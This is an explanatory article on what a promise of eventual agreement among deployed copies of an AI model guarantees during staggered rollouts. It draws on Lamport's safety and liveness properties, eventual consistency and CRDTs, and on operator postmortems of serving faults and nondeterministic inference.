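# Eventual agreement among copies of an AI model, and what it guarantees before they agree

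## Deployed copies, staggered updates and two kinds of guarantee

Eventual agreement among the copies of an AI model is a guarantee that, from some point after an update begins, every running copy will run the same version. The idea comes from distributed systems, the branch of computer science that deals with many computers acting as one service, and database engineers have long relied on a closely related guarantee. It matters for AI because a company that offers a model to the public runs many copies of it and rarely updates them all at once. For hours or days, some users get answers from the old version and others from the new one. A guarantee that the copies will eventually agree may or may not limit what can happen in the meantime. Determining whether it does requires a distinction that the computer scientist Leslie Lamport drew in 1977, between guarantees that nothing bad happens and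 guarantees that something good eventually does.

### One model, many copies

A large language model consists of weights, a very large set of numbers determined by training, and software that uses them to turn a prompt into an answer. The biggest models do not fit on one chip. Production systems therefore split a model across a group of chips and replicate the group to handle more traffic, according to *Tackling the Data-Parallel Load Balancing Bottleneck in LLM Serving* (2026), a paper from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and Huawei. The program that assigns requests may choose among tens to hundreds of these groups. Each group, with its serving software, is one copy of the model, which distributed-systems writers call a "replica". All the deployed copies of a model make up its fleet.

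A load balancer, rather than the user, chooses which copy of the model handles each request. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) examines a year of traffic on a commercial platform, where the load balancer finds the few least busy copies and then picks the one likely to hold most of the conversation so far in its memory. This keeps a heavy user mostly on a single copy in quiet hours, but spreads the same user's requests over many copies within an hour when the platform is busy. While all copies are identical, the choice of copy affects only speed and cost. Once they differ, one person can get responses from both versions in one sitting.

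The copy that starts an answer normally finishes it, because it builds up working memory with every word it produces, and moving that memory to another copy is impractical. An operator who wants to replace a busy copy must therefore let it finish its current answers or cut them off.

The size of the fleet also changes. For one popular model, Nixon and colleagues saw the number of active copies fall over two months as the volume of text to process declined. Copies start and stop for reasons unrelated to updates, and a copy that starts during an update has to load some version of the model.

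### What an update changes, and why copies change at different times

A version of a deployed model is a particular combination of weights, serving code, system prompt (the standing instructions that the operator places ahead of the user's text) and settings, such as how long the model reasons before it answers. A change to any of these makes a new version, so behaviour can change while the weights stay the same. For example, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a period of complaints about the company's coding assistant to a default setting, a fault in the code that manages conversation history, and a line in the system prompt. Operators can roll out such changes on separate schedules, so the number of versions grows quickly. If two updates overlap and each has reached only part of the fleet, copies can be running four different combinations.

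The most obvious reason not to switch every copy at once is to keep the service running. *Update a Deployment Without Downtime*, a manual page for Kubernetes, a widely used system for running many copies of a program, describes two update strategies. "Recreate" stops every old copy before starting any new one, so old and new never run side by side, but for a while nothing runs at all. The default strategy, the rolling update, replaces copies gradually. With standard settings, at most a quarter of the desired number of copies may be missing at any moment, and at most a quarter may run in addition. This keeps the service up, but the operator has to accept a mix of old and new copies during the update.

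Large AI developers have further reasons to stagger updates. Anthropic runs Claude on three makes of chip and sells it through two outside cloud platforms as well as its own, so the same fix has reached different platforms on different dates, as Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* records. The company's engineers also deploy to small "canary" groups first, hoping to catch faults while few users can be affected. Operators who make this a policy use a staged rollout, in which they give the update to a small share of copies or traffic, watch for faults, and then move to larger shares.

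The mixed-version interval is the time from the first copy's update until every copy runs the same version. It has no fixed length. An operator can pause a Kubernetes rollout halfway to inspect it, and the fleet then stays mixed until someone resumes the rollout. A rollout can also stall because new copies fail to start, which Kubernetes flags by default after 600 seconds without progress. If the operator rolls back the update, the copies also end in agreement, but on the earlier version.

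### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists describe a running system by its history, the sequence of states it passes through, and call a requirement on histories a property. In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (1977) wanted to prove properties of programs in which several processes run side by side, where events can occur in far too many orders to test. He separated safety properties, which state that "something will not happen", from liveness properties, which state that "something must happen", because the two need different proof techniques.

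In Lamport's opening example, one process adds messages to a buffer with room for *b* messages, and another removes them. The safety property is that the first process never adds to a full buffer and the second never takes from an empty one. If *n* is the number of messages in the buffer, this means 0 ≤ *n* ≤ *b* at every moment. Lamport proves this without following every possible history. He attaches conditions to the points in each program, then shows that they hold at the start and that no single step by either process can break them. The bound on *n* follows from these conditions. A condition that holds in every state, including intermediate ones, is called an invariant. His example of liveness is termination, which means that a program given correct input eventually stops.

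*A liveness example in TLA+* (2024), a post on the blog Surfing Complexity, illustrates both kinds of guarantee with traffic lights. The safety property is that the north–south and east–west lights are never green together, and the liveness property is that a red light eventually turns green. One photograph of both lights green proves that the safety property was violated, whatever happens afterwards. But a driver who has waited ten minutes at a red light cannot prove that the liveness property was violated, because the light may be slow rather than broken.

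Neither guarantee implies the other. Traffic lights that stay red in every direction forever satisfy the safety property, but nobody gets through. If they all stay green instead, nobody has to wait, but cars collide. *Safety and Liveness Properties* (2020), from the newsletter Computer Things, notes that a system that does nothing satisfies all safety properties.

Adding a deadline to a liveness property turns it into a safety property. "The light will turn green" is a liveness property, but "the light will turn green within two minutes" is a safety property, because a violation can be observed as soon as the two minutes have passed. Computer Things classifies all such real-time requirements as safety properties. Likewise, for a fleet, "all copies will end up on one version" is a liveness property and "all copies will run one version by noon on Friday" is a safety property, although the second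 sounds like just a more precise form of the first.

A safety property, in Lamport's sense, is a requirement that some "bad thing" never happens, and the bad thing need not involve injury or damage. "The clock never runs backwards" is a safety property. So is "the model never declines a request", which a fleet could satisfy while helping people do terrible things. For engineers of aircraft controls or chemical plants, safety means that a system cannot cause damage, whether or not it conforms to its specification, as the course notes of Fort Hays State University's *CSCI 441* put it. *Critical System Properties* (Rushby, 1994) traces that usage to a separate tradition, which grew out of hazard analysis. The two senses overlap only when the property names a particular harm, as in "no copy ever shows one user's data to another". "Harm" and "harmful" are clearer words for danger in the ordinary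 sense.

### Eventual consistency

The idea that copies may differ for now because they will eventually agree comes from databases. Large services store the same data on many machines, for speed and to survive failures, and a change takes time to reach them all. The standard account is *Eventually Consistent* (2008), published on All Things Distributed, the blog of Amazon's chief technology officer, Werner Vogels. Under strong consistency, every read after a completed update returns the new value. Under eventual consistency, the system guarantees only that, if nobody makes further updates to an item, all reads will eventually return its last updated value. Vogels calls the time in between the inconsistency window. A familiar example is the Domain Name System, the internet's directory of site names. When a site's owner changes an entry, some visitors keep getting the old one until the stored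 copies expire.

Suppose *N* machines hold the data, *W* of them must confirm an update before it counts as complete, and each read consults *R* of them. Strong consistency is possible if *W* + *R* > *N*, because every read then consults at least one machine with the new value. Otherwise a read can miss the update entirely, and the system can offer only the weaker guarantee. In a fleet of AI models, each request goes to one copy, so *R* = 1 and strong consistency requires *W* = *N*, which means the update doesn't count as complete until every copy has it. If an operator gives a new version to ten copies out of a thousand and lets all thousand keep answering, *W* + *R* is 11, far below *N*, so the fleet can offer only the weaker guarantee.

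Amazon's engineers had good reason to accept the weaker guarantee. When a network failure splits a system in two, a store that requires its copies to agree must turn some customers away. Amazon's shopping cart instead accepts new items on both sides of the split and merges the carts later, so the store can keep selling. This works because a cart that is briefly out of date does little damage and the merge repairs it. All Things Distributed states that whether inconsistency is acceptable "depends on the client application". The success of eventually consistent databases is therefore evidence about uses like shopping carts and site directories. It applies to AI models only to the extent that a wrong answer from one copy does as little harm and is as easy to repair, which is often not the case once someone has acted on the answer.

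The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds. The University of Washington's *Safety, Liveness, and Consistency*, a set of lecture slides, says of eventual consistency that "the aberrant behaviors are only temporary", and later adds that it is not a safety property. Bailis (2012), in *Safety and Liveness*, shows how easy it is to satisfy a loose version of the guarantee, which requires only that all participants eventually agree on some value. A database whose machines answer 42 to every query, whatever anyone has stored, satisfies it, as does one whose machines return the initial state forever. Vogels's wording excludes both because it specifies which value the machines must agree on, but eventual agreement in a fleet requires only that every copy run the same version, whichever version that is. A fleet can therefore meet it by completing its update, by rolling back, or by ending up with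 every copy on a faulty version.

When a system is described as eventually consistent, Bailis recommends asking which versions it can return at any given time and which version it will settle on. Both questions apply unchanged to a fleet of AI copies.

### A rollout to reason about

Suppose an operator runs 1,000 copies, each answering 1,000 requests an hour, for a total of 1 million an hour. The operator gives an update to 1% of the copies for the first 24 hours, 10% for the next 24, 50% for the next 24, and then all of them.

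| Hours since the start | Copies on the new version | Copies on the old version | Requests an hour answered by the new version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–24 | 10 | 990 | 10,000 |
| 24–48 | 100 | 900 | 100,000 |
| 48–72 | 500 | 500 | 500,000 |
| from 72 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000,000 |

The mixed-version interval lasts 72 hours. For simplicity, the example assumes that each stage takes effect at once, the fleet stays the same size, and the load balancer treats all copies alike. Its traffic is realistic for a large service. The platform that Nixon and colleagues studied handled 6.12 billion requests in a year, or roughly 700,000 an hour, though these were spread over thousands of models.

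Suppose the operator can prove eventual agreement for this fleet, meaning that all 1,000 copies will at some point run the same version and keep running it, whatever happens along the way. Does that proof alone justify calling the rollout safe? In the technical sense, "safe" means that a specified bad thing never happens, even during the 72 hours when the copies run different versions. In the everyday sense, it means that the rollout harms nobody.

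The promise of eventual agreement doesn't specify how long the copies may disagree, what share of them may differ, or which version they will end on. The operator could make the same promise if each stage lasted 24 weeks instead of 24 hours. Any reassurance comes from the schedule and the testing, since the disagreement is temporary, begins with one copy in a hundred, and ends on a version that the operator has presumably tested.

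## Why a promise of eventual agreement rules out no finite history

The operator's promise does not mention the 72 hours in which the copies differ, and it does not restrict them indirectly either, because eventual agreement, taken alone, is compatible with every finite history. Some requirements on how something ends do limit how it gets there. For example, a courier who must arrive with a parcel's seal unbroken cannot break it on the way. Showing that eventual agreement is different requires exact definitions of two kinds of guarantee, safety and liveness, which Lamport had described only informally in 1977. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) supplied a formal definition of liveness to go with one of safety.

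### Exact definitions

A state of the fleet records everything that matters at one moment, including the version on each copy and every message that any copy has sent so far. Every history a system produces is infinite, because if the fleet stops changing, its last state repeats forever. *H* is the set of all infinite histories, and *F* is the set of all finite ones. If α is a finite history and β an infinite one, αβ is α followed by β. A property is a subset of *H*, and a system has the property if every history it can produce lies in that subset.

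A property *P* is a safety property if every history that violates it does so by some identifiable moment, after which nothing can repair the violation. Writing σᵢ for the first *i* states of a history σ, the condition is that for every σ in *H*:

σ ∉ *P* ⇒ ∃*i* ∀β ∈ *H*: σᵢβ ∉ *P*

If one copy shows a user's data to another user at hour 30, the history up to that moment already violates the requirement that no copy ever do so, because every possible continuation contains the disclosure.

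A property *P* is a liveness property if every finite history has at least one continuation that satisfies it:

∀α ∈ *F* ∃β ∈ *H*: αβ ∈ *P*

The two definitions are asymmetric because a bad thing must happen at a particular point, while a good thing may be spread over an infinite history. For example, a process may be required to make progress infinitely often.

Alpern and Schneider argue that no looser definition of liveness would make sense. If some finite history had no acceptable continuation, that history would itself be a bad thing that the property forbids, so the property would be at least partly a safety property. They concede that nobody can prove such a definition correct, since "good thing" and "bad thing" are informal ideas.

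Eventual agreement is the set *A* of histories for which there is a version *v* and a moment *k* such that every copy runs *v* in every state from *k* onwards.

### Extracting the safety part of a promise

Many requirements combine safety and liveness, such as "Every copy ends up on version 2, and no copy ever runs anything but version 1 or 2." Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Their proof also shows how to find everything that a promise implies about finite histories.

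The closure of a property *P*, written cl(*P*), is the set of histories whose every finite beginning has some continuation in *P*. It is the smallest safety property that contains *P*, so any safety property that *P* implies also follows from cl(*P*). Let *L* contain all the histories in *P* and all the histories outside cl(*P*). Any history in both cl(*P*) and *L* must be in *P*, so *P* is their intersection.

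We still need to check that *L* is a liveness property. If a finite history α has a continuation in *P*, that continuation is also in *L*. If it has none, all its continuations fall outside cl(*P*) and are therefore in *L*. *A Lattice-Theoretic Characterization of Safety and Liveness* (Manolios and Trefler, 2003) uses this construction and extends it to settings where the original argument does not apply.

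The closure of the mixed requirement above is "no copy ever runs anything but version 1 or 2". This restricts what can happen at hour 30, but the remaining part of the requirement, that every copy ends up on version 2, does not.

Alpern and Schneider also translate the definitions into topology, the branch of mathematics that deals with nearness. If two histories count as close when they share a long beginning, safety properties are the closed sets and liveness properties are the dense sets, which have members arbitrarily close to every history. Similarly, someone who learns that a number's decimal digits eventually become all zeros learns nothing about its first million digits, because any million digits can have zeros after them.

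### The proof for a fleet

The same reasoning applies to eventual agreement:

1. Let α be any finite history of the fleet. It may contain any amount of harm.
2. Choose a version *v*. Let *t* be the state that matches the last state of α except that every copy now runs *v*. Messages that copies have already sent remain sent.
3. Append *t* to α and repeat it forever, which gives the history α*ttt*…
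4. From the first *t* onwards, every copy runs *v*, so this history belongs to *A*.

Since α could be any finite history, eventual agreement is a liveness property. Suppose it implied some safety property *Q* that excludes at least one history σ. By the definition of safety, σ has a finite beginning σᵢ with no continuation in *Q*. But the steps above produce a continuation of σᵢ that satisfies eventual agreement and must therefore be in *Q*. This is a contradiction, so the only safety property that eventual agreement implies by itself is *H*, which allows every history.

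Eventual agreement is a standard form of liveness. Manolios and Trefler give the example of a symbol occurring only finitely many times in an infinite sequence, a property whose closure is the whole space. If the symbol marks a moment when some copy is not running version *v*, this property is eventual agreement on *v*. Alpern and Schneider (1987), in *Recognizing safety and liveness*, likewise classify "from some point on, always *p*" as a liveness property for any condition *p*.

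In the example rollout, the new version answers 14.64 million of the 72 million requests that arrive before hour 72. Suppose every one of those answers reveals a stranger's private data. All 1,000 copies still run the new version from hour 72 onwards, so the operator has kept the promise in full.

Eventual agreement is an extreme case even among liveness properties. Any history that satisfies it still satisfies it with an arbitrary finite history placed in front, so a suitable continuation doesn't depend on what happened in α. Alpern and Schneider call this absolute liveness. They point out that guaranteed service, the promise that every request eventually gets an answer, lacks it, because a suitable continuation has to answer the requests that α left open.

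People also prove the two kinds of guarantee differently. A liveness proof typically identifies a quantity that keeps falling and cannot fall forever. In the example, this could be the number of copies still on the old version, which goes from 990 to 900 to 500 to 0. That number does not depend on anything the copies tell their users. A safety proof needs an invariant. A proof of eventual agreement may also use invariants, such as that an updated copy never reverts on its own. These describe the interval before agreement, but a reviewer who is told only that the copies will agree does not learn them.

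### Four variations on the promise

The operator could make a stronger promise by naming the version, so that every copy must end up on version 2. This excludes endings in which the operator has rolled back the update or the fleet has settled on a third version, but it still rules out no finite history, because the same proof works with version 2 in place of *v*.

Vogels's guarantee for databases applies only if nobody makes further updates. *Conflict-free Replicated Data Types* (Shapiro, Preguiça and colleagues, 2011) includes the same condition in its informal description. Its formal version requires that every update that reaches one working copy eventually reaches all working copies, that copies with the same updates eventually reach equivalent states, and that every operation finishes.

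A promise that a fleet's copies will agree if updates stop is weaker than an unconditional promise of eventual agreement. It is satisfied by every history that satisfies eventual agreement, and also by every history in which updates never stop. A liveness property remains one when more histories are allowed, so the conditional promise still rules out no finite history. An operator who always has another update under way could keep the conditional promise even if the copies never agreed.

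Before updates stop, users of Bayou, an experimental database, may receive answers that later change. *On Mixing Eventual and Strong Consistency* (Kokociński, Kobus and Wojciechowski, 2019) explains that each Bayou machine carries out operations in a provisional order and can report the results immediately. If an operation with an earlier timestamp then arrives, the machine undoes the later ones and runs them again, possibly with different results. The machines agree once operations stop arriving and they can all reach the machine that sets the final order. But by then a client may have acted on a provisional answer, and the machines' agreement does not undo that action.

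A deadline, such as hour 72 in the example, turns the promise into a safety property, as it did with the traffic lights. In *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, Henzinger (1992) observed that a guarantee of a response within a certain time "has many characteristics of safety", and defined safety and liveness relative to a condition such as the progress of time. The condition matters because if the clock stopped at hour 71, nobody would ever see the deadline missed.

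The deadline rules out only those finite histories in which the copies still differ at or after hour 72. Whatever the copies did in the first 71 hours, they can still all run one version by hour 72. A deadline therefore limits how long the copies differ. Together with a known rate of traffic, it also limits how many requests the mixed fleet can answer, which is 72 million in the example, but it does not restrict the content of those answers.

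Deadlines are also harder to keep, because a network failure can outlast any fixed limit. Bailis notes in *Safety and Liveness* that a system that guaranteed convergence within a set time would have to break its liveness guarantees during such a failure. In a fleet, copies that the operator could not reach before the deadline would have to stop answering.

Strong eventual consistency comes closest to a guarantee about the period before the copies agree. Shapiro and colleagues define it for conflict-free replicated data types, which are data structures that separate machines can change independently and merge automatically. It adds to eventual consistency a requirement called strong convergence, under which any two copies that have received the same updates must be in equivalent states at every moment. If *c*ᵢ is the set of updates that copy *i* has received and *s*ᵢ is its state, then *c*ᵢ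 = *c*ⱼ implies *s*ᵢ ≡ *s*ⱼ. Strong convergence is a nontrivial safety property because a violation is visible as soon as it occurs.

Strong convergence is of little use in a staggered rollout, however, because the problem there involves copies that have received different updates. It would require the ten updated copies to match one another but let them differ from the other 990 in any way.

Strong convergence also does not determine what the copies converge on. If one machine adds an item to a set while another removes it, the designer can let the addition win, let the removal win, follow the machine with the highest network address, or reset the set. Shapiro and colleagues point out that all these rules satisfy strong convergence. They also show that, if additions win, merging can produce a set that no single ordering of the same operations would produce.

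Suppose the set lists the tools a model may use, and the operator never wants web access and access to private files enabled together. Starting from an empty list, one machine adds web access and then removes file access. At the same time, another machine adds file access and then removes web access. Neither machine's list contains both tools before the merge. But when the machines merge their lists, both additions win, and every copy agrees on the combination the operator wanted to exclude.

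Data types of this kind cannot enforce some limits. Kokociński and colleagues give the example of a counter that must never fall below zero. Machines can add to it independently, but if two machines each subtract 1 from a balance of 1, the merged result is −1. Subtraction therefore requires global agreement before it takes effect. Kokociński and colleagues also prove that in systems with sufficiently complex operations, mixing independent operations with ones that require global agreement makes temporary disagreement about the order of events unavoidable.

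### Agreement on a bad version

Even perfect agreement is no evidence that the agreed version is any good, as the database that always answers 42 shows. Bailis also describes a less absurd case, in which the machines accept only every thousandth write. They agree with one another and store only genuine writes, but they discard 99.9% of what users give them. He concludes that a useful notion of convergence must cover the exchange of writes as well as agreement on a common state.

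Real systems can also settle into a bad state. In November 2025, machines at the internet company Cloudflare settled into a failing state after a faulty configuration file spread to them.

The operator could also promise that the version every copy ends up on will have passed certain tests. This is a much better promise about the ending, but as long as at least one version passes the tests, the proof applies again with that version as *v*. A fleet can still give harmful answers for three days before reaching an excellent version.

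### When agreement reveals something about the past

The proof appends a state in which every copy runs *v*, whether or not the fleet could reach it. This is legitimate because *H* contains every sequence of states, including those no real fleet could produce. A real fleet can usually reach agreement anyway, since the operator can update the copies one at a time until they all run *v*. But if no series of possible steps leads from a bad state to agreement, as with the courier's broken seal, then a guarantee of agreement does imply that the bad state never occurs.

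*Safety, Liveness, and Fairness* (Lamport, 2019) gives an example in which a number *x* starts at 1, and every step that changes it multiplies it by a whole number from 2 to 7. A liveness property requires *x* to be odd infinitely often. Without the rule about steps, this property excludes no finite history, because any state may follow any other. But under that rule, once a step multiplies *x* by an even number, no later step can make it odd again. The liveness property and the rule therefore jointly forbid multiplying by 2, 4 or 6, although neither does so alone.

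Abadi and Lamport, in *The Existence of Refinement Mappings*, introduced the term "machine closed" for systems without such hidden prohibitions. Let *M* be the safety property that describes which steps a system can take, and let *L* be a liveness property. The pair is machine closed if every finite history that *M* allows has a continuation that satisfies both *M* and *L*. In terms of closure, *M* = cl(*M* ∩ *L*). They conclude that anyone interested only in finite portions of a machine-closed system's histories can ignore *L*. If a fleet's possible steps and eventual agreement form a machine-closed pair, a reviewer can delete the promise of agreement from any argument about the interval before agreement without weakening that argument.

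The exception is therefore useful only for harms that also prevent agreement, and most of the harms that matter do not. If a copy gives someone dangerous advice at hour 30, the message cannot be unsent, but the operator can still load version 2 onto that copy. The same is true if the copy reveals a secret, deletes a customer's files or sends money to a fraudster. Such harm may be irreversible for the victim, but agreement depends only on which version each copy runs, which the harm does not affect.

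A promise of eventual agreement can, however, rule out some permanent damage to the update mechanism. Suppose a fault in version 1 can leave a copy running but permanently unable to load any other version. If every copy is certain to end up on version 2, this fault never occurs. If the promise doesn't name a version, the fleet could also agree by staying on version 1, so the promise implies only that no two copies ever get stuck on different versions. Both conclusions assume that the operator cannot shut down and replace a stuck copy. Operators usually can, and agreement among the remaining copies is then no evidence that none got stuck.

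Using the promise of agreement to show that no copy can get permanently stuck on version 1 would also be circular, because the operator must already have shown this to prove that the fleet will reach version 2. The absence of permanently stuck copies is a safety property and needs its own proof.

An operator could try to create the exception by building copies that lock themselves to their current version when they detect a rule violation. Guaranteed agreement on version 2 would then imply that no copy ever detected a violation while running version 1. But the operator could guarantee agreement only after proving that no copy would ever detect one. If a copy did detect one, it would stay on version 1 even though it most needed the update.

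A promise of eventual agreement can also rule out some finite histories when it is combined with a second liveness promise. Suppose an operator promises that if any copy ever leaks data, the fleet will end up on version 1, and also promises that if any copy ever leaks data, the fleet will end up on version 2. After a leak, the operator can still keep either promise but not both, so together they mean that no copy ever leaks data. Alpern and Schneider use this construction to prove that any property is the intersection of two liveness properties, provided the system has more than one state. They report that Gordon Plotkin was unhappy with their definition because the intersection of liveness properties need not be a liveness property. Operators are unlikely to write promises like these, but the example shows why a reviewer has to consider a set of guarantees as a whole.

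Computer scientists have disagreed about whether to tolerate such hidden prohibitions. In 1990, Frank Dederichs and Rainer Weber called it an "anomaly" that a property classed as liveness could implicitly exclude finite histories, and recommended avoiding specifications in which this happens. In *Preserving Liveness* (1991), Abadi, Alpern and colleagues agreed that most reasonable specifications would be machine closed, but thought that avoiding all others was neither desirable nor possible. They pointed out that specifications that are not machine closed can arise in a proof that a detailed design implements a simpler one, even when both designs are machine closed.

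Lamport later advised writing system specifications that are machine closed, because otherwise nobody can tell from the rule for steps alone whether a step is allowed. Without machine closure, software that chooses one permitted step at a time can also reach a state from which it can no longer keep its promise. Abadi and colleagues, quoting an earlier paper, describe this as a scheduler "painting itself into a corner". If an operator wants to exclude a particular intermediate state, it is clearer to forbid that state directly than to rely on a promise of eventual agreement.

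### What real databases promise as well

Bailis agrees that working databases are far better than the theory of eventual consistency suggests. Databases such as Riak, Cassandra and DynamoDB often use timestamps to decide which version of an item to keep. They do not return values that nobody has written, and their machines converge on the last value written. The guarantee against returning unwritten values is a safety property, because returning even one such value would violate it.

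Bailis says engineers should state these additional guarantees. He suggests "eventually last-writer-wins, and read-the-last-observed-value in the meantime" as a more accurate description of many such stores. He says vendors usually provide these details in their technical documentation but often omit them from promotional material.

The additional safety guarantees are not sufficient alone either. A database can ensure that users always see their own changes by keeping a separate local copy for each user and never exchanging data, but then the copies never converge. Similarly, an operator can ensure that no copy ever runs an untested version by never updating the fleet, but then any fault in the current version remains. Bailis therefore recommends considering safety and liveness together.

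Fleets of AI models often have other guarantees as well. The Kubernetes limit on how many copies may be missing at once is a safety property, and engineers enforce it separately from the requirement that the rollout eventually finish. A Bailis-style description of the example rollout might be "eventually version 2 on every copy, and only versions 1 and 2 in the meantime". This is more informative than eventual agreement because it specifies which versions can answer a user at hour 30. To rule out a particular harm at that hour, the operator would still have to show that the two versions can't cause it, separately or together.

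## What it means for two copies of a model to agree

A promise that every copy will eventually run version 2 helps predict the service's behaviour only if copies on the same version behave alike. They usually behave almost alike, but the promise does not guarantee it. Two copies can agree in their weights, serving stack or behaviour, and agreement in one does not guarantee agreement in the next.

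Copies agree in weights if they have loaded the same numbers, which an operator can confirm by comparing checksums of their files. They agree in serving stack if everything that turns those numbers into text is also the same. The stack includes the chips, the compiler that translates the serving code for them, the arithmetic precision, the rules for routing requests and the method of choosing each word.

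Copies agree in behaviour if they give the same answers with the same probabilities. If *P*₁(*y* | *x*) is the probability that copy 1 gives answer *y* to input *x*, and *P*₂ is the same for copy 2, the condition is:

*P*₁(*y* | *x*) = *P*₂(*y* | *x*) for every *x* and *y*

Agreement does not require identical answers every time. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every candidate token a score, and the serving software normally picks one at random, favouring high scores. If *z*ᵢ is the score of token *i* and *T* is the temperature setting, the probability of token *i* is proportional to e^(*z*ᵢ/*T*). At temperature 0, the software takes the token with the highest score. At ordinary temperatures, even a single copy answers the same question differently from one time to the next.

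### Same weights, different serving stacks

Some developers publish their models' weights, and many companies then sell access to the same model. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) compares such providers and finds that they differ in speed, supported protocols and how much text the model can take in at once. Some providers also quantize the weights, rounding them to fewer bits to save money. A quantized copy is a borderline case because it derives from the published weights but no longer contains the same numbers.

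Settings alone can cause large differences. The Chinese company Moonshot received complaints about odd benchmark scores for its Kimi models. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes many of these complaints to users who had chosen the wrong settings for picking tokens. Moonshot then enforced the right settings on its own service, but tests still showed widespread differences between that service and other companies' versions of the model.

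A single company's copies of a model can vary in the same way if they run on several kinds of hardware. Anthropic holds its three kinds of chip to "strict equivalence standards" so that users get equally good answers from each. According to its September 2025 postmortem, three overlapping faults broke that equivalence for some users between August and early September that year.

The first fault was in routing. From August 5, some requests to the model Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for much longer inputs, up to a million tokens, and users got worse answers. At first this happened to about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change to load balancing sent more requests to the wrong servers, and the share peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, the company's coding assistant, had at least one message sent to the wrong server.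 The share of misrouted requests was far lower on outside cloud platforms, peaking at 0.18% on Amazon Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% on Google Cloud's Vertex AI.

These averages understate the effect on some users because the routing was "sticky", so follow-up requests tended to go to the same server as the first. Suppose 0.8% of requests are misrouted and each user sends 50. If each request is routed independently, about a third of users get at least one bad answer, but few get more than one or two. If routing is perfectly sticky, 0.8% of users get 50 bad answers in a row and the rest get none.

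Anthropic fixed the routing on September 4. The fix reached the company's own platforms and Vertex AI by September 16, and was still being rolled out on Bedrock when the postmortem was published.

The second fault was a misconfiguration that engineers deployed on August 25 to servers using Google's TPU chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. Some people who asked questions in English got answers containing Thai or Chinese characters, and some code had obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2, when the company reversed the change. It did not affect customers on the outside platforms.

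The third fault came from the compiler for the TPU chips and could remove the most likely token from consideration. Claude computes token probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler was allowed to convert some steps to 32 bits for speed. Steps that should have agreed on the most likely token therefore ran at different precisions and sometimes disagreed, so the token was dropped. Engineers had noticed this in December 2024 and added a workaround.

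In late August 2025, they rewrote the code to fix the mismatch and removed the workaround, which they thought they no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding a deeper fault in a fast, approximate method of finding the most likely tokens. This method returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes (the number of requests a server processes together) and model configurations. The fault also depended on which operations ran before or after it and on whether debugging tools were switched on, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

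Anthropic confirmed this fault only for Haiku 3.5. It suspected that some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 were also affected, but could not reproduce the problem on Sonnet 4. The company reversed the change for all three and switched to an exact method of finding the most likely tokens. This fix slightly changed which unlikely tokens the software could select, and Anthropic said in its postmortem that a few users may need to adjust their settings.

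All three faults were in infrastructure, so comparing the weights on different servers would not have revealed them. The company's evaluations missed them too, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake.

### Same serving stack, different answers

Even copies with the same weights and serving stack can answer the same prompt differently at temperature 0, where chance should play no part. This happens because computers round numbers to a limited precision, so the order of addition affects the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1.

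Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why the order varies. A server processes requests in batches, and the batch size affects how the chip divides up its sums. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the server, so a busy copy and a quiet copy can compute slightly different scores for the same request. If two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one scores higher, and the copies then generate every later token from different text. *LLM-42* (2026) describes the same process, in which small errors pass from layer to layer until they change a token.

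Thinking Machines Lab gave the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open model 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 different answers, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed on Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued "Queens, New York" and 8 continued "New York City".

When the laboratory rewrote the relevant operations so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 answers were identical. The change slowed serving, and a test on a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar option in SGLang, a widely used serving program.

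Differences in rounding can also affect test scores. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four small models at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. One reasoning model's accuracy on 30 competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the combinations with a common 16-bit format, and zero with 32-bit arithmetic.

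Most of that variation came from chance in how near ties were resolved, rather than a lasting difference in ability. When Yuan and colleagues let the same model choose tokens at random and averaged 64 attempts at each problem, the standard deviation across six combinations of chip count and batch size was 0.37 percentage points. Such copies nearly agree in behaviour even though their individual answers differ. These differences matter little for most questions, but rounding could just as easily decide a near tie between declining a dangerous request and complying with it.

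### Product changes, conversation history and memory

Anthropic's second postmortem, from April 2026, gives dates for the three product changes that caused the complaints about Claude Code. None of them changed the model's weights, and the company confirmed that its API (the interface developers' programs use to access the model) and the servers behind it were unaffected.

| Change | In force in 2026 | Models affected |
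|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 – April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Earlier reasoning repeatedly deleted in some sessions | March 26 – April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| System prompt told the model to write less | April 16 – April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

The company lowered the default reasoning effort because the model sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared frozen. In internal tests, the model was only slightly less intelligent on most tasks at the lower setting, but users noticed and asked for the old default back.

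The change to the system prompt limited the model to 25 words between tool calls, and to 100 words in final answers unless a task needed more. The change passed several weeks of internal testing. During the later investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the instruction.

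The changes reached different users on different dates, so together they looked like a general, inconsistent decline. In late March, for example, an engineer using Opus 4.6 through Claude Code could be subject to both changes then in force, while a developer using it through the API avoided them.

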